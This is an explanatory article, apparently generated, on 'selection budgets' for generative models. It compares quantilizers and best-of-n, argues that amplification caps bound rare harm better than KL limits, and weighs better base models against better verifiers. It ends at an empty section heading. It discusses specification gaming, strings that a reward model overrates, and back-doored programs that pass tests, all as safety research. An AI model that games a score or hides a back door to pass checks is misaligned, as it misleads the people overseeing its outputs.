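# When a Task Needs More Selection Than Is Safe: Better Base Models, Better Checking and Splitting the Task

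## What a selection budget is, and when a task exceeds it

A generative AI model, such as a language model, assigns a probability to every possible output and draws one at random, so two runs on the same request usually differ. Developers use this variation by drawing many outputs, scoring each one and keeping the best. This gives the user a better output than a single draw usually would, without changing the model. The method is popular for mathematics and programming, where the draws often include a correct answer even if most of them are wrong.

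Selection can also make harmful outputs more likely. Suppose a model produces something harmful once in a million draws, and the harmful output scores very well. Keeping the best of a thousand draws then makes harm about a thousand times more likely. A selection budget is a cap on the amount of selection, set so that harm stays below a rate the developer can tolerate. But good outputs for a hard task are also rare, so finding one may take more selection than the budget allows.

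### How selection multiplies probabilities

Selection starts from a trusted model, called the base model or reference model. The base distribution is the set of outputs this model gives, with their probabilities, before any selection. "Trusted" means only that the model rarely produces harmful outputs, at some harm rate h per draw. The amplification factor is the most by which selection multiplies any output's base probability. Its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits of selection, so a factor of 2 is one bit and a factor of 100 is about 6.64 bits.

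The simplest selector to analyse is the quantilizer, which picks an action at random from the best fraction q of the base distribution instead of taking the top-scoring one. Jessica Taylor introduced it in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a 2016 paper for AAAI's *AI, Ethics, and Society* workshop. She was worried about agents that pursue a goal as hard as they can when the goal leaves something out. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, gives the example of an agent that has to make money on the stock market. If nothing in its goal counts against a market crash, the most profitable plan may well include one.

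With q = 0.01, a quantilizer ranks all possible outputs by score and keeps the top ones that together hold 1% of the base probability. It then samples from these in the base model's proportions. Their probabilities must now add up to 1 instead of 0.01, so each is multiplied by 100, and the probability of every other output drops to zero. (If an output straddles the cut, its probability is multiplied by less than 100.) *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves in a short lemma that, in general, no output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before.

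Quantilizing multiplies the probability of each output by at most 1/q. If the harmful outputs have a total base probability of h, their total probability after quantilizing is therefore at most h/q. This harm bound doesn't depend on the scores or on knowing which outputs are harmful, so it holds even if the developer cannot recognise harm, provided that h is correct.

Taylor's own version limits expected damage, using the same sum with each output weighted by the damage it does. In MIRI's examples, a 0.1-quantilizer does at most 10 times the expected damage of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. Taylor also showed that no other strategy achieves a higher expected score under the same cap. This is because, if no output may have more than 1/q times its base probability, the highest expected score comes from giving exactly that much to the best outputs and nothing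 to the others.

The bound on expected harm does not always hold. Carey splits an agent's true performance into the part the score measures and a hidden part it leaves out, and finds that quantilizing has the best guarantee when the hidden part has an upper limit. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, a quantilizer with q below 1 has no guarantee. The base model's large harms may have been balanced by large benefits, and selection can keep the harms while losing the benefits. A bound on the probability of a harmful event avoids this problem because probabilities cannot be negative, so they cannot offset one another. However, that bound covers only a single decision, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

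A cap on harm also doesn't guarantee good results. Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks (a car between two hills, a hopping robot and video pinball), each with a score that differed from true performance. In all three, agents trained to maximize the score got a high score but did badly at the real task, and the quantilizers did better at it. The strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, did much better than plain imitation of the human demonstrations on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

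Developers more often use best-of-n. As *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes it, the base model generates n independent responses, a reward model scores each one, and the system returns the response with the highest score. A reward model is a function that assigns each response a number representing human preference or the correctness of code. A larger n raises the expected score, with diminishing returns, but requires more computation.

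Best-of-n returns one of n draws, so its response can be harmful only if at least one draw is harmful. Each draw is harmful with probability h, and the probability that at least one of n events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the response is harmful with probability at most nh. The same reasoning applies to any set of outputs, so the amplification factor is at most n.

*Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (2026) derives how much picking the best of n draws changes the probability of each output. It ranks outputs by score on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a base draw is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale. The best of n draws falls below a point u only if all n do, which has probability u^n. Differentiating gives the density n·u^(n-1), which is the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of outputs at rank u. This factor reaches n only at the top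 of the scale, where u = 1.

Best-of-100 and a 0.01-quantilizer therefore have the same cap, 100, but the quantilizer always picks from the top 1%, while best-of-100 does so about 63% of the time. The other 37% of the time, none of the hundred draws lands there. Both are cases of one procedure, which draws m outputs and picks at random among the k that score highest. On average the m draws contain mh harmful ones, so even if all of those are among the top k, the pick is harmful with probability at most (m/k)h. Best-of-n is the case where m = n and k = 1, and a quantilizer is the limit as m grows with k/m held at q.

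### The budget and the floor

Let H be the highest harm rate the developer will tolerate. An amplification factor A guarantees only that the harm rate is at most A·h, and this bound is within H when A is at most H/h. The selection budget is this limit on A expressed in bits, log2(H/h).

Let p be the success rate, the probability that one output of the base model does the task. The same bound applies to the set of successful outputs, so selection can raise their total probability from p to at most A·p. Reaching a success probability of S requires an amplification factor A of at least S/p, whatever the selection method. In bits, this minimum is log2(S/p), the selection floor.

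A real procedure can reach the floor. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) analyse a method called rewind-and-repeat, which draws from the base model until an output passes a threshold. If a fraction w of base outputs pass, the method takes 1/w draws on average, and every passing output becomes exactly 1/w times as likely as before. A verifier is whatever decides which outputs pass, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a scoring model or a person. With a perfect verifier, the passing outputs are exactly the successful ones, so w equals p, success is certain, and the method uses log2(1/p) bits, the floor for S = 1.

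Together, the two limits mean that a task fits its budget only if S/p is at most H/h, or equivalently, if Sh/p is at most H. Whether a task fits therefore depends on the ratio of harmful to successful outputs in the base distribution. A task at which the model succeeds one time in a billion may fit comfortably if harmful outputs are far rarer than successful ones.

When a task exceeds the budget, the developer loses the budget's guarantee, but harm will not necessarily occur at the rate the bound allows. The bound is a worst case, which selection reaches only when the harmful outputs score at the top, as a program with a hidden back door might if it passed every test. If harmful outputs pass no more often than others do, selecting for a pass keeps their probability no higher than h. The developer needs a budget because they usually don't know which case is closer to the truth.

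The guarantee also depends on h, which is hard to establish. A developer who draws three million outputs and finds no harm can be about 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million, provided that the search would have caught any harm. The rate must be the model's own, which can be above zero even if the people it learned from have a harm rate of zero. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies base models that learn to predict what trusted people would do. In an unfamiliar situation, such a model has to leave some probability on actions those people would never take, because its data cannot rule them out. Selection can then multiply that probability.

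### Why the budget is not a KL budget

Most of the literature on selection measures it with the KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence rather than the amplification factor. Selection multiplies each output's probability by some factor. The amplification factor is the largest of these, and the KL divergence is the average of their logarithms over the selected outputs. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

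The KL divergence and the logarithm of the amplification factor are both Rényi divergences, a family indexed by a number called the order. The KL divergence has order 1. *Rényi Divergence and Majorization* (2010) shows that at infinite order, the divergence is the logarithm of the largest ratio of new to old probability over all events. That ratio is the amplification factor. *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) proves that the divergence never falls as the order rises. So a cap on the amplification factor always caps the KL divergence at the same number of bits, but the reverse does not hold.

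For best-of-n, the usual formula for the KL divergence is log(n) - (n-1)/n nats. It comes from averaging the logarithm of the density n·u^(n-1) over that same density. The constant n contributes log(n), and the factor u^(n-1) contributes -(n-1)/n. For n = 100 the result is 3.62 nats, or 5.2 bits, compared with 6.64 bits for the cap on amplification. *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a 2022 OpenAI post on what happens when a system optimizes an imperfect measure, uses the KL divergence to measure how much optimization has taken place. In OpenAI's experiments, reinforcement learning, which trains the model itself towards a higher score, could typically reach around 10 nats before true performance began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 draws to reach 10 nats.

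Many papers used the formula as an exact value, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, 0 and 1, where 1 scores higher. Best-of-n returns 0 only if every draw is 0, which has probability 1/2^n. As n grows, the probability of selecting 1 approaches 1, and the true KL divergence approaches but never exceeds log(2), or 0.69 nats. The formula's value grows without limit, and at n = 100 it is 3.62 nats, more than five times the true value.

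In this example, an output that starts with a probability of one half can at most double in probability, so the true amplification factor never exceeds 2, or one bit, however many draws there are. The number of draws sets an upper limit on the amount of selection, but the true amount may be far lower.

The formula becomes inaccurate when the draws start to repeat. Beirami and colleagues show that it is close to exact as long as n² times the probability of the most likely output is far below 1. This is often true for a long program or essay. The formula was already loose at n of about 20 when Google's Gemma model was asked "What is the capital of France?" They also extend the bound to a version of best-of-n that selects block by block as the model writes. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves the inequality under weaker assumptions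 and gives a bound for every Rényi order. For n = 100, this bound is 5.2 bits at order 1 and 5.65 bits at order 2. As the order grows, it approaches log(n), or 6.64 bits, which agrees with the cap of n.

So far the difference looks like a bit or two, hardly worth a quarrel. For rare harm it is enormous. Suppose a developer gives up the cap on amplification and limits only the KL divergence, to 4.6 nats, which is again 6.64 bits. How likely can an event of base probability x become? The worst case puts as much probability as it can on the event and leaves everything else in its old proportions. The new probability y then solves

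y·log(y/x) + (1-y)·log((1-y)/(1-x)) = 4.6.

*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses this equation to find the worst-case chance that a system stays stuck in one state. Substituting harm rates for x gives the following.

| Harm rate of the base model | Most harm under a KL limit of 6.64 bits | Most harm under an amplification factor of 100 (6.64 bits) |
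|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 75% | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 38% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 25% | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a trillion | 18% | 1 in 10 billion |

If the base model produces harmful outputs one time in a million, the KL limit permits harm in 38% of cases, nearly four thousand times what the amplification cap permits. Making the base model a million times safer only lowers the figure to 18%. The KL limit permits this much harm because it restricts an average. In the 38% case, harmful outputs have become about 380,000 times as likely, which is 18.5 bits, but the harmless outputs that make up the other 62% of draws have become slightly less likely, so the average is 6.64 bits.

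Giving a harmful outcome a small probability takes even less KL divergence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that raising an outcome's probability from a tiny q to a small α takes about α·log(α/q) nats. Going from one in a million to one in a hundred therefore takes less than a tenth of a nat. The paper uses this approximation to prove that if the errors in a score are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare, a model can reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence from the base model while being no more useful than it.

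A KL limit rules out any output to which the base model gives probability zero, because producing it would make the KL divergence infinite. Cohen and colleagues point out that total variation distance, another common measure, lacks this property, so a limit of 1% on it lets a previously impossible harm happen 1% of the time. A KL limit also restricts outputs that are possible but extremely improbable. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings of text that a reward model would overrate, and the best one they found was so unlikely under Meta's Llama 2-chat model that using it one time in a hundred would use 13.35 nats. A harm that the base model produces one time in a million is rare enough to miss in testing, but producing it one time in a hundred would use far fewer nats.

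The same choice of measure comes up in work on copyright, where the harmful event is reproducing a protected text and the base model is one that never saw it. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) restates the guarantee with the largest ratio, which bounds the probability of every event directly. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) also proves a version for KL divergence, but only if the log-ratio stays close to its average except with some small probability δ, which is added to the bound. When the probability of harm is one in a million, δ would have to be tiny too. In the 38% case the log-ratio is never near its average, so the bound is useless. Even so, *Anchored Decoding* (2026), a method for using a stronger but riskier model while staying within a fixed divergence from a safe one, works mainly with KL.

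KL is popular partly because it is an average, which can be estimated from samples. The largest ratio is harder to estimate because it may belong to an output that no sample contains. Quantilizers and best-of-n avoid this difficulty because their caps on the ratio, 1/q and n, hold by construction.

### A program with four functions

A developer asks a base model to write a program made of four functions. The model gets each function right one time in ten, independently of the others. All four are right with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, so p is 1 in 10,000. One program in a million is harmful (it might contain a deliberate security hole), and the developer will accept harm in at most 1 program in 10,000.

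The selection budget is log2(H/h), where h is the harm rate and H is the highest harm rate the developer will tolerate. Here H is 100 times h, so the budget is log2(100), or 6.64 bits. Near-certain success on the task takes at least log2(10,000), or 13.3 bits, which is twice the budget.

Because bits are logarithms, needing twice as many bits as is safe means needing an amplification factor of 10,000 when only 100 is safe. If the developer exceeds the budget and draws programs until one passes a perfect test of the four functions, this takes 10,000 draws on average, and the bound on harm rises to 1%, a hundred times the tolerated rate. If the developer stays within the budget, the chance of getting a correct program is at most 100 × 1/10,000, or 1%. Accepting a correct program only half the time saves just one bit, so the task still needs 12.3 bits.

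The developer can respond in three ways. They can start from a better model that writes the whole program correctly more often, so that finding a correct program takes less selection. They can check outputs better, so that selection isn't wasted on programs that only look right, and harmful programs fail the checks more often. Or they can split the task and select each function separately, so that no single selection requires four rare successes at once.

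## The case for starting from a better model

The selection floor, log2(S/p), depends on the model only through its success rate p. Each time p doubles, the floor falls by one bit, whatever the task or selection method. A better model helps even when nobody can check its outputs well, because more of them are right before any checking.

With the original model, the four-function program needs 13.3 bits, but the budget is 6.64. If the developer finds a model that gets each function right 31.6% of the time instead of 10%, the chance of getting all four right rises to 1 in 100, and the task needs 6.64 bits, exactly the budget. The developer draws 100 programs on average instead of 10,000, and the bound on harm falls from 1% to 1 in 10,000, the rate they will tolerate. This works only if the new model still writes a harmful program no more than once in a million draws, since a higher harm rate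 would shrink the budget.

| Success on each function | Success on the program (p) | Bits needed for near-certain success | Bound on harm if h stays at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 13.3 | 1 in 100 |
| 31.6% | 1 in 100 | 6.64 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 16 | 4 | 1 in 62,500 |
| 90% | about 2 in 3 | 0.6 | about 1 in 660,000 |

Improvements compound because the task has several parts. Raising the success rate on each function from 10% to 50% saves 2.3 bits on a single function and 9.3 bits on the four-function program, and would save 18.6 bits on a program with eight functions.

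A better model can also be cheaper, because the developer pays for training once but for sampling on every task. Here the better model saves 9,900 draws per program. If each draw costs one cent, that saves $99 per program, so a training run costing $500,000 would pay for itself after about 5,000 programs.

### Coverage

A developer usually has many tasks and needs a model that produces good outputs often enough for selection to find them. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) precisely defines this property, called coverage, and shows that best-of-n depends on it.

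Their definition compares the model with a target, such as an expert who does the task well. For each response, take the target's probability of giving it and divide by the model's. The coverage profile at M is the chance that a response drawn from the target has a ratio of at least M:

Cov_M = P[target(y) / model(y) ≥ M], with y drawn from the target.

Despite the name, a low value is good. If Cov_100 is 5%, then 5% of what the expert would write is at least 100 times rarer in the model's output than in the expert's. Selection would have to multiply a response's probability by this ratio to make it as common as it is in the target. So the coverage profile gives the share of good responses that need at least a given number of bits of selection.

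For the program, let the target be the correct programs, in the proportions the base model produces them. Each has a ratio of 1/p, or 10,000, so Cov_M is 100% for every M up to 10,000 and zero above that. With the better model, Cov_M falls to zero above 100.

If a model has good coverage, a moderate number of draws is enough. Suppose the target always succeeds and Cov_M is at most one half. Then at least half of the target's probability lies on responses with a ratio below M. The model gives each of these responses more than 1/M of the probability the target gives it, so it gives them at least 1/(2M) in total. The chance that n draws all miss them is at most (1 - 1/(2M))^n, which is less than e^(-n/(2M)), so n = 2M·log(1/ε) draws keep the failure rate below ε. This number is proportional to M but grows slowly with reliability, and cutting the failure rate from 10% to 1% only doubles it. Chen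 and colleagues' general result also covers many prompts and partial rewards, and shows that best-of-n falls short of the target's average reward by at most Cov_M + ε.

These extra draws take more computation, but they need not use up any of the selection budget. To have a 99% chance of at least one correct program from the better model, the developer has to draw 459. The general cap for best-of-459 is 8.8 bits, which is over the budget. But suppose the verifier only passes or fails programs, passes every correct one, and the developer picks at random among those that pass. The amplification then depends on the share of base outputs that pass, as with rewind-and-repeat. That share is at least 1 in 100, so the amplification factor is at most 100.

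When a model covers the target poorly, best-of-n fails on some tasks. One can construct such a task for any model and target by counting as successes only the responses that the target is at least 2n times as likely to give as the model is. The target succeeds with probability Cov_2n. Each draw from the model succeeds with at most 1/(2n) of that probability, so n draws include a success with probability at most half of Cov_2n. A better verifier can't fix this, because the right responses are usually missing from the draws. This is a worst case, and a real task may well accept other responses that the model does give.

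Chen and colleagues also prove that ordinary pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text, tends to improve coverage, provided that the training data contain good responses. But a lower average error doesn't always mean better coverage. In one experiment they trained a small language model to find paths through graphs. The correct path followed one rule in 90% of the examples and the opposite rule in the other 10%. Working out which rule applied was too hard for the model. The KL divergence between the data and the model kept falling throughout training, but coverage was best partway through and then got worse, as the model came to fit the more common rule and lost the rarer one. Choosing the version with the lowest error would therefore have given a worse model for best-of-n.

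### Training compared with extra samples

The coverage profile is hard to measure because nobody knows the target's exact probabilities. Researchers instead report pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k draws is right. Selection among k draws could not exceed this share, and reaching it requires a verifier that always recognises a right answer.

Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, used it to compare training with sampling. They taught models to answer questions by writing them as logical formulas and running Z3, a program that tests whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. They drew attempts from a teacher model and kept those that reached the right answer with a meaningful formula. Then they trained their own models to imitate these attempts and to prefer them to failed or poorly supported ones. They tested a model with 4 billion parameters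 on 180 new problems, before and after training. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

| Model | Draws per problem | At least one draw right | Every draw right | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4 | 84.8% | 39.5% | 110,900 |
| Before training | 16 | 91.1% | 13.9% | 443,700 |
| After training | 1 | 86.9% | 86.9% | 16,700 |
| After training | 4 | 94.8% | 74.3% | 66,900 |

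Best-of-4 sampling from the trained model beat best-of-16 from the original and used 6.6 times fewer tokens. It also applies at most 2 bits of selection, compared with up to 4 for best-of-16. A single draw from the trained model, with no selection, did not quite match best-of-16 from the original but used about 27 times fewer tokens.

Training helped most where the original model was weak. In a larger set of 7,254 problems, the original 4-billion-parameter model got all four draws wrong on 215, and the trained model solved 96% of these at least once. A 27-billion-parameter model was already right 99.1% of the time before training, so it had little to gain. Most of the tasks offer a choice of answers, so a few lucky guesses can raise pass@4. The comparison also stops at 16 draws, while the program's budget allows 100.

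Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, report a similar result for a much larger model. Thomson Reuters started from Qwen3.5-397B, whose weights are public, and trained it further, mainly for legal, tax and news work. A single answer from the trained model scored 71.9 on average across four groups of tasks. The original model scored 71.2 with Fusion, which draws three answers and has the model combine them in a fourth call. The trained model therefore did slightly better with one call per question instead of four, although the gap on factual accuracy was only 0.1 points. Fusion added 6.1 points to the original model's score and 2.0 to the trained model's. The final training run cost less than $450,000, but the whole project cost about $40 million, mostly for research and infrastructure that the company can reuse.

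The Thomson result is evidence about cost more than about bits. Fusion writes a new answer instead of picking one of the draws, so the cap of n on amplification doesn't apply to it. The team also tried ordinary selection with reward models, but the scores were so weakly related to true quality that selection was close to random. It recovered about 15% of the gap between an average draw and the best one, compared with about 40% for Fusion. This is a strong argument for the better model in work like legal drafting, which has no test suite, because the extra draws contained better answers but the developer had no reliable way to pick them out.

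### When training loses coverage

Training can raise a model's success rate on a single draw but reduce the number of problems for which many draws include a correct answer to select. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, studied reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. The trained models solved more problems with few draws, but the base models caught up at tens or hundreds of draws and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at 128 draws. In another run, success on a single draw rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 draws (pass@256) steadily fell.

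Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and for 24 of the 25 problems they found at least one solution with valid reasoning. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that training mostly made solutions the base model could already produce more common. Sampling more randomly from the trained model recovered only part of the loss.

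Mathematics and code are plentiful in pre-training data, so the result might differ for tasks in which a model uses tools over many steps. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested this with 14 pairs of models, each a base model and the version its developer had trained further, on three tool-use benchmarks with up to 128 attempts per task. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the base version of Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters solved over 85% of the tasks at least once, compared with 56% for the trained version.

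The trained version was more consistent in both its successes and its failures. It solved 26% of tasks on every attempt, up from zero, but it never solved 44%, up from 12.4%. The share it solved on some attempts but not others fell from 87.6% to 30%, and these are the only tasks where retrying helps. The paper's "sharpening tax" measures how much training reduces the benefit of retrying, relative to how often the model's first attempt fails. At 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark.

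The effect depended on model size. On WebShop, the 31-billion-parameter base model overtook its trained version after about three attempts, but the 4-billion-parameter one still had not after 128. Oh and colleagues suggest that large models have more rare but useful behaviours, and so can lose more in training. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports the opposite pattern. Its trained models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead over their base versions, while the lead of a 1.5-billion-parameter model shrank. But that test used different tasks and stopped at 16 attempts, so the larger trained models might still have lost their lead by 100.

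The WebShop figures warrant some caution. The base models were given a special prompt and a more forgiving way of reading their tool calls, while the trained models used each benchmark's standard set-up because they performed worse with the same help. The models' developers also haven't fully disclosed how they trained them, so the comparison can't isolate the cause. Oh and colleagues' own training runs are better evidence of the cause. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with a standard reinforcement learning method. Success on a single attempt rose from 20.7% to 46.5%, while pass@128 fell from 76.6% to 55%.

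Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, point out that standard training maximizes the average score of one response, whereas best-of-n depends on the best few responses a model gives. Training can raise the average by removing a rare approach that usually fails, even if only that approach ever solves certain problems.

The loss is partly avoidable. In the Sokoban experiment, Oh and colleagues also drew more varied attempts on puzzles the model kept failing and less varied ones on puzzles it had mastered. This raised single-attempt success to 61.1% and pass@128 to 69.7%. Both figures beat standard training, but coverage was still below the base model's. Li and colleagues trained directly for best-of-n, estimating the top of the score distribution from a few draws, and got better best-of-n results than standard training on instruction-following tasks. *Controlling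 Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) adapts existing reinforcement learning methods to reward success within k draws.

Learning from a stronger model seems to work better still. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much more capable model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of draws they tried. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) adds a teacher's help on problems at or beyond the edge of what the base model can solve, then applies reinforcement learning. This combination raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Sequent-Prover, which lost no coverage in its tests, also learned from a teacher's attempts. A teacher can supply solutions that the base model would almost never have found, while reinforcement learning alone works with what the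 model already produces. Even for recalling facts, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning were well ahead up to 64 draws but that the gap narrowed towards 256, which suggests that training mostly made facts the model already had easier to recall.

This also limits how far a developer can get by training on the difficult task itself. A trainer who rewards only correct programs would see about one success in 10,000 draws from the original model. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that when only the final result earns a reward, any training method may in the worst case need exponentially many output checks to improve much on the base model. (Whether selection during such training counts against the budget is a separate question.) The larger savings in the table above are therefore more likely to come from better pre-training or a capable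 teacher.

### Choosing a model to select from

A developer who still plans to select afterwards can't tell from the average success rate alone how much selection will help. Suppose a company needs many different four-function programs, and the better model is right in 1% of draws overall. If each program has a 1% chance of being right on each draw, the best of 100 draws is correct 63% of the time, assuming a perfect verifier. If the model always gets 1% of the programs right and the rest wrong, the best of 100 draws is correct only 1% of the time, the same as a single draw, and taking more draws wouldn't help.

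A developer should compare models by their success rate after as much selection as the budget allows. A budget of 6.64 bits allows best-of-100, so the developer should compare pass@100 or, if their verifier makes mistakes, the success rate they actually get with it. On WebShop, a developer with this budget should prefer the trained version of the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, which is still ahead of the base version at 128 draws. For the 31-billion-parameter model, they should prefer the base version, which overtakes the trained one at about three draws, or 1.6 bits. A developer with a budget below one bit can't use even best-of-2, and is better off with the trained version of both models. This assumes that the two versions have the same harm rate. If they don't, their budgets also differ, and the developer has to compare the success rate of each version at its own budget.

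Testing for lost coverage takes fairly few attempts per task when there are many tasks. Oh and colleagues found that the sharpening tax at 8 attempts, measured on half of the tasks, predicted the tax at 32 attempts on the other half, with a rank correlation of 0.85 across the 42 combinations. For any single task, however, a developer learns very little from a few attempts. If a model writes a correct program once in 100 attempts, eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time, and the developer then can't tell the task apart from one that the model never gets right.

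## The case for better checking

A verifier can recognise outputs that succeed at the task, as a test suite does when it runs the four functions, or harmful outputs, as a security review does when it checks for back doors. Developers often use one tool for both jobs, but the two affect the budget differently. Better recognition of success lets selection achieve more but uses more bits, while better recognition of harm increases the budget.

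### Recognising success

A verifier that passes or fails each output can make two kinds of mistake. A false accept is a wrong output that passes, and a false reject is a right output that fails. Let a be the share of wrong outputs that pass and r the share of right outputs that fail. The share of all base outputs that pass is then

w = p(1 - r) + (1 - p)a.

A developer who draws outputs until one passes uses log2(1/w) bits, as with rewind-and-repeat. The accepted output is right with probability S = p(1 - r)/w.

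The formula for S doesn't include the number of draws. More draws make it more likely that some output passes, but they don't change the share of passing outputs that are correct. False accepts therefore cap the success rate, however much computation the developer uses.

False rejects waste bits instead. Rearranging the formula for S gives

log2(1/w) = log2(S/p) + log2(1/(1 - r)).

The term log2(S/p) is the selection floor, so a verifier that rejects a fraction r of the right outputs uses exactly log2(1/(1 - r)) bits more than the minimum for the success it achieves. Rejecting half of the right outputs wastes one bit, and rejecting 10% of them wastes 0.15 bits. A verifier with no false rejects wastes nothing, even if it accepts many wrong outputs.

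Take the better model from the previous section, which writes a correct program one time in 100, and a verifier with no false rejects.

| Wrong programs that pass | Accepted programs that are right | Bits used | Bound on harm if h is 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16.8% | 4.07 | about 1 in 59,500 |
| 1% | 50.3% | 5.65 | about 1 in 19,900 |
| 0.1% | 91.0% | 6.51 | about 1 in 11,000 |
| None | 100% | 6.64 | 1 in 10,000 |

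Cutting the tests' false-accept rate from 5% to 0.1% raises the chance that the accepted program is right from 17% to 91%, but it also uses 2.4 more bits of selection and raises the bound on harm more than fivefold. A better success verifier is not a safety measure in itself, because it makes selection stronger.

Better checking also can't reduce the selection needed below the floor, so with the original model even a perfect verifier leaves the program over budget. An imperfect verifier makes things worse. If 0.1% of wrong programs pass, only 9% of the accepted programs are right, and selection has already used 9.8 bits. As a rule of thumb, about half of the accepted outputs are right when the false accept rate equals the success rate, so the verifier must be more accurate when success is rarer.

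### Resampling with imperfect verifiers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the cap on two sets of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Each problem comes with a few unit tests, which run the code on chosen inputs and check the results against the right answers. Extended versions of both sets add many more hidden tests. They drew at least 200 programs per HumanEval problem and 50 per MBPP problem from models of varying strength, kept the programs that passed the original tests, and ran them on the extended ones. A program that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones was a false accept. One false accept was a program meant to return only the positive numbers in a list. It wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers.

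The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that were wrong. For some models, this share was so large that even unlimited draws could not match a single draw from GPT-4o. Part of this pattern follows from the formula for S. If 1% of wrong programs pass, 99% of passing programs are right for a model that succeeds half the time, and 92% for a model that succeeds 10% of the time. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models also understand the tasks less well, and so write fragile programs that happen to fit the tests.

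They then gave a right program one point, deducted up to eight for an accepted wrong program, and gave zero when no program passed. When a wrong program lost four points, the best number of draws was five or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even though extra draws carried no penalty. At a high enough penalty for wrong programs, the best number was zero. Extra draws lowered the score because the models solve easy problems within a few attempts, so later draws go mostly to hard problems, where a wrong program is more likely to pass before a right one turns up.

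The models date from 2024 or earlier, and much of the effect came from a subset of problems with poor tests, so the best number of draws will differ for other models and problems. But the cap follows from arithmetic and applies to any model.

Many tasks have no tests at all, and the verifier is a reward model. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, bound how far best-of-n can fall short of the highest possible average reward. Part of their bound shrinks towards zero as n grows. The rest is the reward model's largest error multiplied by

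1/√(base probability of the truly best responses) + 1/√(base probability of the top-scoring responses),

and no number of draws reduces it. If the truly best responses are the correct programs, the first fraction is 100 for the original model and 10 for the better one. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, the bound therefore guarantees nothing once the largest error reaches 1% with the original model, or 10% with the better one. This is a worst case, but it suggests that a developer with a poor scorer gains twice from a better base model.

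Aminian and colleagues also tested a small language model on prompts designed to expose safety weaknesses, using a separate AI judge as the measure of true quality. When they used a weak reward model to select answers, quality fell at large n. A variant called soft best-of-n reduced the drop. It picks one of the n draws at random, with probability proportional to e^(β × score), rather than always taking the top-scoring draw. β sets how strongly it favours high scores.

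Soft best-of-n also uses fewer bits. If scores run from 0 to R, a draw has the best chance of being picked when it scores R and all the others score 0. That chance is 1/(1 + (n-1)e^(-βR)). There are n draws, so no output can become more than

n/(1 + (n-1)e^(-βR))

times as likely as in the base model. Aminian and colleagues prove that the logarithm of this expression bounds the KL divergence, but the argument here shows that the expression caps the amplification factor too. With n = 100 and βR = 3, the cap is about 17, or 4.1 bits, compared with 6.64 bits for ordinary best-of-100.

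A developer can't tell from a reward model's scores when extra draws have begun to make the chosen answers worse. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a reward model to choose answers to 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems, with 512 stored answers per problem from each of three models. As the number of answers it chose from grew, the average score of the chosen answer kept rising, but its accuracy peaked and then fell.

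Schweisthal and colleagues propose estimating true performance at each n before choosing one. For a given n, the factor by which best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability depends only on how the answer ranks by score, so a single pool of base-model samples with known true results is enough to evaluate many values of n. Their cautious rule picks the n whose improvement over a single draw has the highest lower confidence limit, and goes back to a single draw if no such limit is above zero. They call this a "no-harm" guarantee, but it covers only average performance, so a rare harmful output could still become much more common.

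### How a harm check enlarges the budget

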